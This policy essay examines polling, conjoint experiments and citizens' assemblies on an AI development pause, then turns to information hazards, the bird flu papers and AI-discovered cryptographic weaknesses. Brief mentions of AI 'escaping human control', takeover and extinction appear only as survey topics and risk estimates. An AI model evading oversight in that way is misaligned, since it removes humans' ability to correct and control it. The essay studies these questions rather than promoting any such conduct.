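Depending on the alternative offered, voters preferred a ban by almost four to one or rejected it by three to one, so a campaigner and an AI company could truthfully report opposite results. The "ban" was a moratorium on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. The institute found a similar effect for local data centres. Support for a ban, worded identically in both cases, was 57% when the alternative was a data centre without AI rules and 38% when the alternative had guardrails.

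The preference for standards resembles the conditional permission that deliberating groups gave to solar geoengineering research. But the institute's description of the standards included guardrails to prevent AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control. Respondents who assumed these guardrails would work had no reason to want a ban as well. Whether anyone can build them is a major disagreement between supporters and opponents of a pause.

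Answers in the same survey also depended heavily on the question format. When asked to agree or disagree, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Only 21% chose the fairly similar moratorium on AI more powerful than today's systems when mandatory standards were also an option. Part of the difference is that smarter-than-human AI is a narrower category. But people also tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when they aren't offered an alternative.

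### Experiments that vary the rules

In a conjoint experiment, researchers show people pairs of proposals whose features vary independently and at random, and ask which they prefer. This lets the researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice. In the largest recent conjoint experiment on AI, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI", came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

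Safety mattered about four times as much as either of the other features. On average, people chose proposals with the safety aim about 56% of the time and those with the innovation aim about 44% of the time. These averages understate the preference for safety because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs. When the aims differed, people must have chosen safety roughly 60% of the time. This is a clear preference, but much weaker than in the Fox poll, where 8 in 10 chose careful development.

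The preference for safety was weakest in India and China, and in China it was not statistically significant. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones, Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. The American and Chinese results are a problem for supporters of a joint pause, since those two countries' agreement would matter most.

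The experiment does not measure how much people would give up for safety. None of the proposals stopped or delayed anything, or gave a number of lives, a sum of money or a probability. The introductions described the risks and benefits of AI at work, in policing and in warfare, not human extinction. The 60% who chose safety might want to halt the most advanced models, or they might only want to stop employers from using unreliable software.

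*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked people to estimate the likelihood that AI leads to human extinction within a decade or two, using a slider that started at 0%. It also asked whether society should accelerate, maintain, slow or indefinitely pause AI progress. A correlation between the two answers would not show that the estimate caused the policy preference, because people who already dislike AI might give higher estimates. To test whether probabilities affect policy preferences, researchers would have to state different probabilities to randomly assigned groups of respondents.

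The closest thing to a stated tolerance for risk comes from Australia. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. Michael Noetel (2026), one of the researchers, infers that the public wants AI to have its own safety regulation, as aviation and nuclear power do. That inference seems fair, but the 1 in 30 million figure is harder to interpret. A 1 in 30 million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to about 270 expected deaths, and few respondents can have meant to choose that number. Respondents also weren't asked what they would give up to meet the standard.

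### What happened when people heard the argument

The polls above mostly record the views of people who have thought little about AI catastrophe. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied what happens when people hear the case for worrying about it. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

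*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on 89 people who completed matching surveys before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Because these ranges are so wide, the average is a better measure of the change, and it rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of the 89) gave the same answer both times.

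The less people already knew about the subject, the more likely they were to raise their estimate.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

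Newcomers also became more confident. Before the event, people with different levels of familiarity had given similar estimates, but afterwards those who knew less about the subject tended to give higher ones. This could be because a good speaker persuaded people who had not heard the replies to the argument, or because the argument is sound and the experts had already taken it into account. The expert figure is based on only two people, too few to help decide between these explanations.

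The study has serious limits, most of which Kestin and Soares acknowledge. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. There was no control group, and nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later. Some people may have felt pressure to report higher estimates after listening to Soares, although they answered anonymously. Soares is an unusual co-author because he was the main speaker and a prominent supporter of banning advanced AI.

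Even if the effect is real, it followed a talk by one advocate, not a balanced briefing. Participants in the Meta and Stanford forums, who discussed how AI products should behave, came away more positive about AI. These results suggest that the choice of subject and speakers can push opinion in either direction. The Harvard audience also never said what it would give up to reduce the risk, so the study can show a change in beliefs about danger but not how people weigh that danger against benefits.

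### Scale and probability

Psychologists have good reason to doubt that people multiply probabilities by losses. In a 1993 study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If people are similarly insensitive to scale about AI, they may react to a catastrophe that kills 10 million people much as they would to one that kills everyone, even though the break-even points differ by a factor of 800.

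Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber found in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) that most people did not consider human extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity. More people did when prompted to think about the long-term consequences. A briefing that mentions future generations could therefore change participants' judgments without adding any facts about AI. Leaving future generations out would also influence participants.

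People can be just as insensitive to probability. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee reported in 2001 that people would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. For the same chances of losing $20, the medians were $1 and $18. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect, and argues that when an outcome provokes strong emotion, people focus on how bad it is and barely consider how likely it is. On this account, a vivid description of extinction could produce the same support for a pause whether the pause lowered the risk by ten percentage points or by a thousandth of a point.

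*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 1,100 people in Germany rated statements about what AI might do within a decade. Perceived risks and benefits explained about 96% of the differences in how positively people rated the 71 statements on average, and expected likelihood had no significant effect. This resembles probability neglect but is weak evidence of it, because people were judging how good or bad each development would be. Someone can sensibly consider an AI takeover terrible whether its probability is 1% or 50%, though ignoring that probability would be a mistake when deciding what to give up to prevent it.

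Rare disasters can also seem too remote to matter. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues showed in 2004 that people tend to give rare events too much weight when they read the odds, and too little when they learn the odds from experience. Years of using a chatbot without any disaster may therefore lead people to give the risk too little weight, while reading the odds in an assembly's briefing could lead them to give it too much.

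*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of US voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some who called extinction likely may have thought it was centuries away or that voting could not prevent it. Others may have ticked "likely" to express general unease. Pollsters can also encourage such answers by asking questions that assume the danger is real. YouGov once redesigned its survey on AI and extinction for this reason. It first asked how likely AI was to end humanity, then skipped the question about concern for anyone who said it was impossible.

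Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people avoid thinking about extinction because reminders of death make them defensive and because they underestimate exponential growth. In a test of messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilizing them, while jobs and children were the most effective. This result is useful to campaigners, which is the paper's purpose. The fear-of-death explanation is less certain, because a large replication project, *Many Labs 4*, failed to reproduce a classic finding behind it. People may also have ignored the messages about extinction because they didn't believe them.

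### Whether discussion makes groups more extreme

Members of an assembly would talk to one another as well as receive information. In many experiments since the 1960s, discussion has moved groups further in the direction their members already leaned, a tendency called group polarization. If most members favour a slowdown, they will hear more arguments for it than against it, and some will shift to keep up with the others. In 2005, Sunstein, Reid Hastie and David Schkade assembled small groups of like-minded people in two Colorado cities, one liberal and one conservative, to discuss subjects such as climate change. Most groups' views became more extreme and more uniform.

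Fishkin replies that deliberative polls do not polarize people in this way. Organizers mix people of different views at random, a moderator keeps the discussion balanced, and participants answer a confidential questionnaire instead of having to agree on a verdict. He and his colleagues have found no consistent tendency for small groups in these polls to become more extreme. In a 2019 deliberative poll, more than 500 American voters spent a weekend discussing immigration, health care and other subjects, and Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them the most. Sunstein accepts that the conditions of a deliberative poll can prevent polarization.

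Fishkin's evidence is good, but it may not fully apply to a pause on AI. Parties can move closer together while the whole group moves toward one end of the scale, and random mixing helps only if participants disagree enough. In the Quinnipiac poll, 19% wanted companies to keep the current pace or go faster. If participants chosen by lottery held those views in the same proportions, about 19% of tables of eight would have nobody from that group. With CBS's figures, only about 1% of tables would have nobody from it. The risk of polarization therefore depends on which poll better describes the public, and organizers would be wise to assign dissenters to tables deliberately.

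Assemblies and juries also lack some of the safeguards in a deliberative poll, because members usually draft a common text and vote on it. The British jury on embryo editing leaned in favour from its first vote, and its support grew much stronger over the last two days. This may have been group polarization, or the jurors may have found the arguments for change more convincing. Telling which would require comparison groups that heard the same witnesses but did not discuss the evidence.

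### The missing study

No published study appears to show how a representative sample of people weighs a risk of extinction against the benefits of AI after a balanced briefing. The polls use representative samples but provide almost no information, and the audience at the Harvard event received information but was very unrepresentative. The deliberative polls on AI had better samples and briefings but covered other subjects.

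Such a study would not be hard to design. Organizers could tell randomly chosen participants that a two-year delay lowers the probability of extinction by 0.001, 0.1 or 10 percentage points, and vary how many people would die because of the delay. They could ask the same questions of one control group that receives no briefing and another that reads the briefing but does not discuss it. If support for the delay hardly changed between 0.001 and 10 points, a government should be reluctant to treat the result as a considered trade-off. If support rose steadily, the organizers could estimate how large the reduction in risk must be for half the participants to accept the delay. Showing everyone several versions side by side might also help, since people usually pay more attention to numbers when they can compare them.

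The organizers should present these figures as hypothetical, because experts don't agree on the real ones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%, and the average was about 16%. In the same survey, 15.6% of researchers favoured much faster progress over the next five years and 4.8% favoured much slower progress. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. The others may have become more worried as they learned about the subject, or they may have studied it because they were already worried. Hypothetical figures would let participants say which risks they would accept without first deciding which experts to believe.

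The wording of the risk would need as much care as its size. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk that each frontier company may create, for example at 1% a month. A company that used its full allowance would create a risk of about 11% over a year. The paper's alternative is a deadline that limits how many months any AI capability may be delayed. Because a ceiling leaves the delay open-ended and a deadline does not limit the risk, participants would need to see estimates of both before choosing.

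## Whether outsiders accept a decision because a mini-public backed it

Even if an assembly weighed such estimates carefully and voted to limit AI development, almost everyone subject to the limit would not have taken part. An assembly of 100 people in a country of 50 million adults leaves out 99.9998% of them. These outsiders might accept the limit because people like them chose it after hearing the evidence. They might also resent it, or never learn that the assembly took place. Political scientists have studied these reactions mainly with survey experiments that measure perceived legitimacy.

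### How the experiments work

Respondents read a short account of how a government made a decision, often written as a newspaper article. The researchers vary whether a mini-public took part, what it recommended and whether the authorities followed its advice. Respondents then rate how fair the process was and how willing they are to accept the result. Because each respondent receives a version at random, the researchers can attribute differences in the average ratings to the details they varied.

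Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, applied this design to 1,309 Irish adults in the winter of 2020–21. Respondents gave their opinion on a basic income of €200 a week for every adult, which would replace most other benefits, and later read that the decision had gone the other way. The researchers made everyone lose because winners tend to consider almost any process fair. In one version, there was no mini-public. In another, a citizens' assembly had disagreed with the respondent and the final decision followed its advice. In the third, the assembly had agreed with the respondent but the final decision went against its advice. Half the respondents read that parliament had made the decision, and half that voters had made it in a referendum.

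These accounts are brief and fictional, and nobody loses money or has to change jobs because of them. Respondents also can't help noticing the mini-public, although many people have never heard of such bodies, including about half of the American respondents and 40% of the Irish ones in *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?* (Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger 2024). The experiments therefore estimate how a mini-public could affect acceptance of a decision if the public knew about the mini-public.

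### Compared with politicians alone

Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, surveyed 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, in the summer of 2020. Respondents read about the Flemish government spending an extra €10 million on transport. In some versions the government decided alone, and in others it first asked 50 randomly selected citizens to recommend two measures. When it adopted both, respondents rated the process 0.64 points fairer on a seven-point scale than when it decided alone, and were 0.45 points more willing to accept the result. Their trust in the government to make good transport decisions was only 0.20 points higher, and their general trust in it did not differ significantly. Perceived fairness and acceptance were also higher than when the government consulted experts and interest groups widely. The sample came from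 a volunteer panel with too many older, educated men, so the exact figures may not hold for all of Flanders.

Mini-publics do less well when compared with other ways of asking for advice. *The right kind of participation?* (Jacobs and Kaufmann, 2021) found that people considered a decision more legitimate with a mini-public than with no citizen participation, but no more legitimate than with a group of self-selected citizens. *Deliberative, Representative, or Both?* (Graham, 2026) compared citizens' assemblies with five other sources of advice in an experiment with 2,376 people. Assemblies raised perceived legitimacy but ranked in the middle. Experts and written consultations raised it more, and only opinion polls lowered it. Because this experiment covered 42 policy issues, its result depends much less on the choice of subject than those of the Irish and Flemish experiments.

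These findings are awkward for supporters of sortition. The open questionnaire in "GM Nation?" badly misrepresented British opinion, yet people may find such a process just as legitimate as an assembly chosen by lottery. A government that wanted only public acceptance could run an open consultation and save the cost of an assembly.

However, people do seem to care about selection when they can compare methods directly. Goldberg and colleagues showed respondents pairs of mini-publics with different features, and respondents tended to choose random selection over self-selection, large groups over small ones, and clear majorities over narrow ones. Someone who reads about a single process can't make that comparison, and in Graham's experiment, stressing that an assembly was representative, that it deliberated, or both made no noticeable difference.

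Outsiders may find mini-publics appealing partly because the members seem like them. Muradova and Suiter (2022), in *Public compliance with difficult political decisions in times of a pandemic*, describe a survey in Northern Ireland in which people's sense that a mini-public's members were like them was an important predictor of how legitimate they thought it was. Lafont would reply that resemblance is a poor reason to defer to a majority that may not share one's values. The survey can't show whether people should defer on this basis, but it suggests that many do.

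### People who dislike the outcome

A restriction mostly needs the acceptance of people who oppose it. The Irish experiment is especially useful because the decision went against every respondent. The averages below are on scales from 0 to 10 and come from adding up the effects that Germann and colleagues estimated.

| How the decision was made | Fairness | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament alone | 4.7 | 5.5 |
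| Parliament, following an assembly | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Parliament, overruling an assembly | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Referendum alone | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Referendum, agreeing with an assembly | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Referendum, overruling an assembly | 6.9 | 7.0 |

When parliament followed an assembly, losers rated the process 1.2 points fairer than when parliament acted alone, and were 0.8 points more willing to accept the result. As a share of the scale, these gains are close to the Flemish ones. But a referendum without an assembly did better than a parliament with one, perhaps because a referendum gives every voter a say.

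People who distrusted politicians accounted for most of the assembly's effect. This offers some hope that an assembly can reach citizens whom ministers can't. Respondents with strong opinions about basic income reacted much like those with weak ones.

Other studies are less encouraging about acceptance. Graham found that advice raised perceived legitimacy most among people on the losing side but did not make them more willing to accept the outcome. In Flanders, the gain in acceptance was not statistically significant among people who strongly disliked the measures, although they still thought the process was fairer. Goldberg and Bächtiger (2022), in *Catching the ‘Deliberative Wave’?*, surveyed 2,039 people in Germany and found that they were 6.5 percentage points more likely to favour a citizens' forum if its conclusions matched their own views, one of the largest effects in the study.

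On balance, a mini-public is better at persuading people who lose out that a decision was fair than at getting them to go along with it. The losers in these experiments also had little at stake. An Irish respondent who wanted a basic income could call its rejection fair without giving anything up, but a virologist who accepts a ban on her experiments may lose her career.

### When the authorities ignore the advice

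In the Irish experiment, overruling the assembly removed most of its benefit but did no measurable harm compared with having no assembly. Respondents still thought the process was about half a point fairer, and were about as willing to accept the result. Germann and colleagues had expected people to mind less when voters overruled the assembly than when politicians did, but found no significant difference.

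When the Flemish government rejected both recommendations, respondents rated the process 0.64 points less fair than if it had never consulted the panel, and were 0.53 points less willing to accept the outcome. These losses were roughly as large as the gains from following the panel. General trust in the government also fell by 0.24 points. Adopting one of the two recommendations seemed to leave the government slightly worse off than deciding alone, by 0.15 to 0.32 points, but Van Dijk and Lefevere treat this result as exploratory.

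An older experiment suggests why asking people for their opinion can backfire. John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse had a decision-maker split $20 with each participant, always keeping $17. The decision-maker seemed less fair to participants who had been able to speak up beforehand than to those who hadn't. Those who could speak up saw that their opinion had made no difference, while the others could suppose that nobody knew what they wanted.

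It isn't clear why the Irish respondents were more forgiving. They had more reason to be angry, since an assembly had taken their side and lost. People in Ireland may expect less because they have seen governments accept some assemblies' proposals and drop others. In Flanders, the government rejected the advice of a panel it had convened itself, which may have looked insincere. Van Dijk and Lefevere did not test whether a good explanation would have softened the reaction, though a government that turned down a moratorium on AI training would presumably offer an explanation.

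The Flemish result matters because authorities often don't adopt everything a mini-public recommends. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an OECD review of 55 mini-publics in which authorities carried out all of the recommendations in about 40% of cases, some in about 50% and none in about 10%. If people elsewhere react as the Flemish did, more than half of these mini-publics may have left those who heard about them less satisfied than if none had been held. The genome editing juries probably avoided this effect because few people had heard of them.

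### Advising or deciding

 

Goldberg and colleagues showed 6,057 people in the United States, Ireland and Finland pairs of mini-publics that also differed in their powers. Respondents were about 4 percentage points less likely to choose a mini-public that made binding decisions than one that advised elected officials. They neither favoured nor avoided one whose recommendations went to a referendum. They were 5.7 points more likely to choose a group that mixed citizens with politicians than one made up only of citizens. The results were nearly the same in all three countries, although Ireland has much more experience with assemblies.

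Goldberg and colleagues conclude that citizens are "very reluctant" to give mini-publics power, which seems too strong for a difference of 4 points. Respondents rated mini-publics 4.85 out of 7 on average as a way to involve citizens. People who had taken part in one and people who trusted their fellow citizens to decide were more open to binding decisions, but even these groups did not clearly favour them. In Germany, Goldberg and Bächtiger also found a general preference for advice, though people dissatisfied with politics were mostly indifferent.

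*Perception of the legitimacy of citizens' assemblies in deeply divided places* reports that the public in Northern Ireland supported decision-making by a citizens' assembly even when they disagreed with the decision, though people with strong ideological views supported it less. Elected politicians opposed letting an assembly make decisions but were more willing to receive recommendations from one. People may well tolerate a binding assembly when they consider it on its own, but still prefer an advisory one when they can choose.

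The preference for advice fits the theoretical case for leaving the final decision to an accountable institution. But although the public wants governments to be free to reject an assembly's advice, it thinks less of them when they do, at least in Flanders. So a government that would never accept a pause on AI development should probably not ask an assembly whether to have one.

### Abortion in Ireland and climate policy in France

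Ireland's constitution had banned abortion in almost all circumstances since 1983. In 2016 parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly selected members and a judge as chair, with abortion as its first subject. After five weekends of meetings, 64% of the members who voted wanted abortion to be legal for any reason, most of them with a time limit. A parliamentary committee then proposed a limit of 12 weeks. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters agreed to remove the ban, and parliament passed the new law that December.

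This sequence closely matches the most favourable conditions in the Irish experiment, in which an assembly and a referendum produced the same result. Germann and colleagues also cite a survey in which about two-thirds of Irish voters had heard of the assembly and around half could identify its main features, such as random selection.

The assembly's effect on acceptance is still hard to isolate. Opponents largely conceded defeat after the vote, but they might have done so after a referendum without an assembly. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three-quarters of voters said they had made up their minds long before. The assembly may have mattered more to politicians, who had avoided the subject for years and could now point to the work of 99 ordinary citizens. It also recommended lifting a prohibition, so the case isn't evidence of how people would react to an assembly that recommended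 imposing one.

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate recommended restrictions. President Emmanuel Macron convened it after the "yellow vest" protests, which had begun over a fuel tax, and promised to pass on its proposals "without filter". Its 150 members met from October 2019 to June 2020 and produced 149 proposals. By the count Germann and colleagues cite, the government rejected 53% of the recommendations and weakened or otherwise changed another 37%, leaving about one in ten intact. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights on routes a train could cover in under four hours, but the law set the threshold at two and a half hours.

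They also asked for a moratorium on 5G mobile networks until someone had assessed the effects on health and the climate. This is one of the few cases in which a national mini-public has called for a halt to a new technology. In September 2020, Macron dismissed opponents of 5G by invoking the Amish and oil lamps, and the government began auctioning 5G frequencies two weeks later. The moratorium never became law, so nobody learned whether the telephone companies it would have bound would have accepted it more readily because citizens had proposed it.

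The members were angry, and at their last session, in early 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had taken their proposals into account. The Flemish experiment suggests that outsiders who followed the story would also have been less satisfied than if Macron had never asked citizens for proposals, and his promise probably lowered their satisfaction further. But the effect on French opinion is hard to isolate, because the pandemic changed French politics in the same months and there is no comparable case without a convention.

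### Restrictions, companies and other countries

None of these experiments studied limits on dangerous research or AI. In the closest one, Muradova and Suiter surveyed 2,088 people in the United States and Britain in April 2020. Respondents read a realistic news item about the government extending a Covid-19 lockdown. In different versions, the extension followed deliberation by citizens, a public consultation, deliberation by politicians or none of these. The mini-public did not make people more willing to comply, and could make those who distrusted mini-publics less willing.

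Muradova and Suiter had considered beforehand that this might happen because people may want quick, central decisions in an emergency, and a government that stops to convene an assembly may appear not to take the threat seriously. Campaigners for an AI pause could run into the same problem if they call the danger urgent and then propose months of deliberation. The comparison is limited, though, because the danger was already visible in April 2020 and many respondents were probably determined to comply whatever they read. A lockdown also confined the respondents themselves, while a limit on training AI models would mostly bind a few companies.

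In the German experiment, support for citizens' forums was lowest when the subject was cryptocurrency, the more technical and less prominent of the two technical subjects. Goldberg and Bächtiger suggest that people may doubt whether ordinary citizens can handle something so complex. Rules for virus experiments or AI training could raise similar doubts, although AI is now much more prominent than cryptocurrency was. An assembly's backing will also help little if people never learn its reasons. The University of Turku's *Citizens’ Jury Statement Increased Readers’ Knowledge of the Issue* (2026) reports that, in a Finnish field experiment, reading a real citizens' jury's statement on forest policy increased people's knowledge of the issue.

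The experiments measure what citizens think, so they don't show whether companies would obey a limit. An AI developer's decision to obey depends on the chance of getting caught, the size of the penalty and whether its rivals obey too. Public acceptance can still help indirectly. Legislators are more likely to pass a popular limit and keep it when companies lobby against it, and employees may be more willing to report violations. Deliberation might also change how people see a company that sponsors it. Kim, Dale and Tsoir examine this in *Rebuilding Trust?* using Meta's forum on chatbots, but they study participants, not the outsiders or competitors who would have to accept the result.

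Foreign governments have even less reason to defer to a mini-public. If people trust one because its members resemble them, people in China would have little reason to trust an assembly of Americans, and Chinese officials might take its vote for a pause as a chance to catch up. The Northern Irish findings are mildly encouraging about whether rival communities will accept an assembly's decision, but both communities there could expect to have members in it. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Chinese respondents preferred national AI rules to international ones, so even a joint assembly might struggle to win acceptance. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving people in both countries the same account of a joint pause and varying whether American citizens, Chinese citizens or a mixed group had recommended it.

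## Whether citizens can judge information they may not be shown

Outsiders can test an assembly's decision against their own values only if they learn the reasons and evidence for it, but a restriction on dangerous knowledge may work only if that evidence stays secret. Suppose an assembly votes to suspend a line of research after its members see a method for forging the digital signatures that banks rely on. Publishing the method may help criminals, but if it stays secret, a researcher who loses her project can't check whether it works or whether the members understood it. The Cambridge board of 1976 avoided this conflict because it considered accidental leaks, not misuse of the findings.

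### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), Nick Bostrom classified the ways true information can cause harm. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be enough for a capable person to work out the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to information that is already available, because an attacker then learns which of thousands of published facts is worth studying.

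An organizer can deal with a data hazard by removing the details, since citizens don't need a virus's sequence to discuss who should have it. Idea hazards are harder to handle because the question itself can reveal the dangerous idea. If a government asked 100 people whether to publish a fast attack on a particular signature scheme, it would show intelligence services where to look. Press coverage, which organizers usually want, would make the attention hazard worse.

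Bostrom thought the best response to hazardous information was often to do nothing rather than keep it secret, because people generally gain much more from information than they lose from it.

### Secret facts and public rules

Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson require reasons to be public, but in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996) they argued that a secret can be justified if citizens have been able to debate publicly whether to allow it. Thompson developed the idea in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), where he said a government may hide a fact or a policy only if the decision to hide it was not itself made in secret. For example, a city can debate whether its police may use unmarked cars and still keep the number plates secret.

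Immanuel Kant proposed a related test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795): a policy that affects other people's rights is unjust if it would fail once announced. A rule requiring companies to withhold the details of a software flaw until the software's users are safe would pass. A rule allowing an intelligence agency to leave flaws unpatched for its own spying might not, since foreign customers could stop buying the software.

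When a US agency finds such a flaw, officials from several departments decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw for intelligence work. For years the government disclosed little about how they decided, but in 2017 the White House published a charter listing the departments involved and the considerations they weigh. The individual decisions are still mostly secret. Publishing the charter partly meets Thompson's condition, although the executive itself wrote it.

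Gutmann and Thompson's answer is incomplete because citizens can't judge a secrecy rule without knowing how officials apply it. Even a reasonable-sounding rule, such as "withhold only what could cause mass deaths", would be a bad one if officials withheld a thousand papers a year and were wrong about most of them. Public debate about the rule is therefore of limited use unless the government also publishes some facts about how it is applied, such as the number of cases, the length of the delays and the details of old cases that are no longer dangerous.

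### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two research teams modified H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study human flu. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. By then, nearly 600 people were known to have caught H5N1, mostly from poultry, and more than half had died. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

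The US government, which had funded both projects, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. The board consists mostly of scientists and advises the government on research that others could misuse. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never recommended this for a paper before. The recommendation wasn't binding, but the journals delayed publication. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause on similar experiments, which ended up lasting a year.

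In February the World Health Organization brought 22 people together in Geneva, including the leaders of both research teams, representatives of the journals and funders, and scientists from countries that had supplied virus samples. The group preferred full publication after a delay. At the end of March, the American board met again to consider revised papers and hear a classified briefing. It now supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's.

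The board said it had changed its mind partly because the revised papers were clearer and most members no longer thought the data would immediately help someone cause harm. Members had also heard that the findings could help health officials recognize dangerous viruses in poultry. Another reason was that nobody had found a workable way to give the full papers only to people who needed them, since export controls and freedom of information law stood in the way. The journals therefore had to choose, in effect, between publishing the details to everyone and sharing them with almost no one.

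Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained afterwards that officials had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". The Australian jurors on genome editing had a similar complaint. An outsider could examine their list of witnesses, but nobody without a clearance could tell whether the classified briefing in Washington was balanced.

The people consulted were virologists, public health and security specialists, editors, funders and officials, and nobody convened a group of lay people. Lay people could hardly have judged whether the methods would help an attacker, but they could have considered how much risk to accept for better surveillance. The 12–6 vote suggests that the evidence did not settle that question, since 18 well-informed people heard the same briefing and still disagreed.

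A lay group meeting in public in December 2011 would also have lacked important information. Early accounts gave many people the impression that Fouchier's virus was highly contagious and lethal in ferrets. He later explained that the ferrets that caught it through the air had not died. Secrecy would have kept the group from knowing this, and it might have voted for secrecy partly as a result.

### The funding pause

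In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for certain "gain-of-function" studies. The pause covered experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease in mammals. The government then commissioned a long risk-benefit assessment and an ethical analysis, asked the biosecurity board for advice, and supported two public meetings at the National Academies.

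Anyone could attend the meetings or send comments, so this process was much more open than the one in 2012. But no one tried to bring in people who had no prior interest in virology. In 2016 the board recommended that the government use an advisory body designed for transparency and public engagement in future reviews of its policy.

The government ended the pause in December 2017. Under the new framework, a federal panel reviewed risky proposals before they were funded, but the government did not name the panel's members or publish its reviews. In 2019 *Science* reported that the panel had approved work in both Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories without a public announcement. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby objected that the public could not see how officials had weighed the risks. Their complaint seems justified, because officials could have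 published the expected benefits, the safety conditions and any dissenting opinions without describing laboratory methods.

In May 2025 President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again, pending a new policy.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who signed them. During 2026, AI models became good enough at it to find weaknesses that human experts had missed. AI companies released three sets of findings in very different ways. The table draws on Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026); CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers; and the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on 5 December.

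| Findings | Danger | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on HAWK, a newer signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES (July) | No system in use affected | Both findings in detail |
| A quantum attack on some lattice cryptography, a leading defence against quantum computers (November) | Far beyond practical reach | The mathematics, with an assessment by outside experts |
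| Weaknesses in some cryptography that protects the internet (December) | No immediate threat to the public | That the weaknesses exist, but not the methods or exact dates of discovery |

This is a sensible pattern, with less disclosure where the danger is greater. But outsiders can check it only for the first two rows.

The government had known about the most sensitive findings for months. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA) of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal it.

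The Reuters story that Geo News ran as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports that all three companies paused such research at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all of them did. The joint statement does not mention a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI said instead that they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security and were strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks.

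Reuters reported that the NSA is also considering permanent rules. Under them, people in the AI industry might need an American security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might get a first look at significant findings. Some foreign cryptographers fear that the government would classify their own work and then forbid them to see it. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

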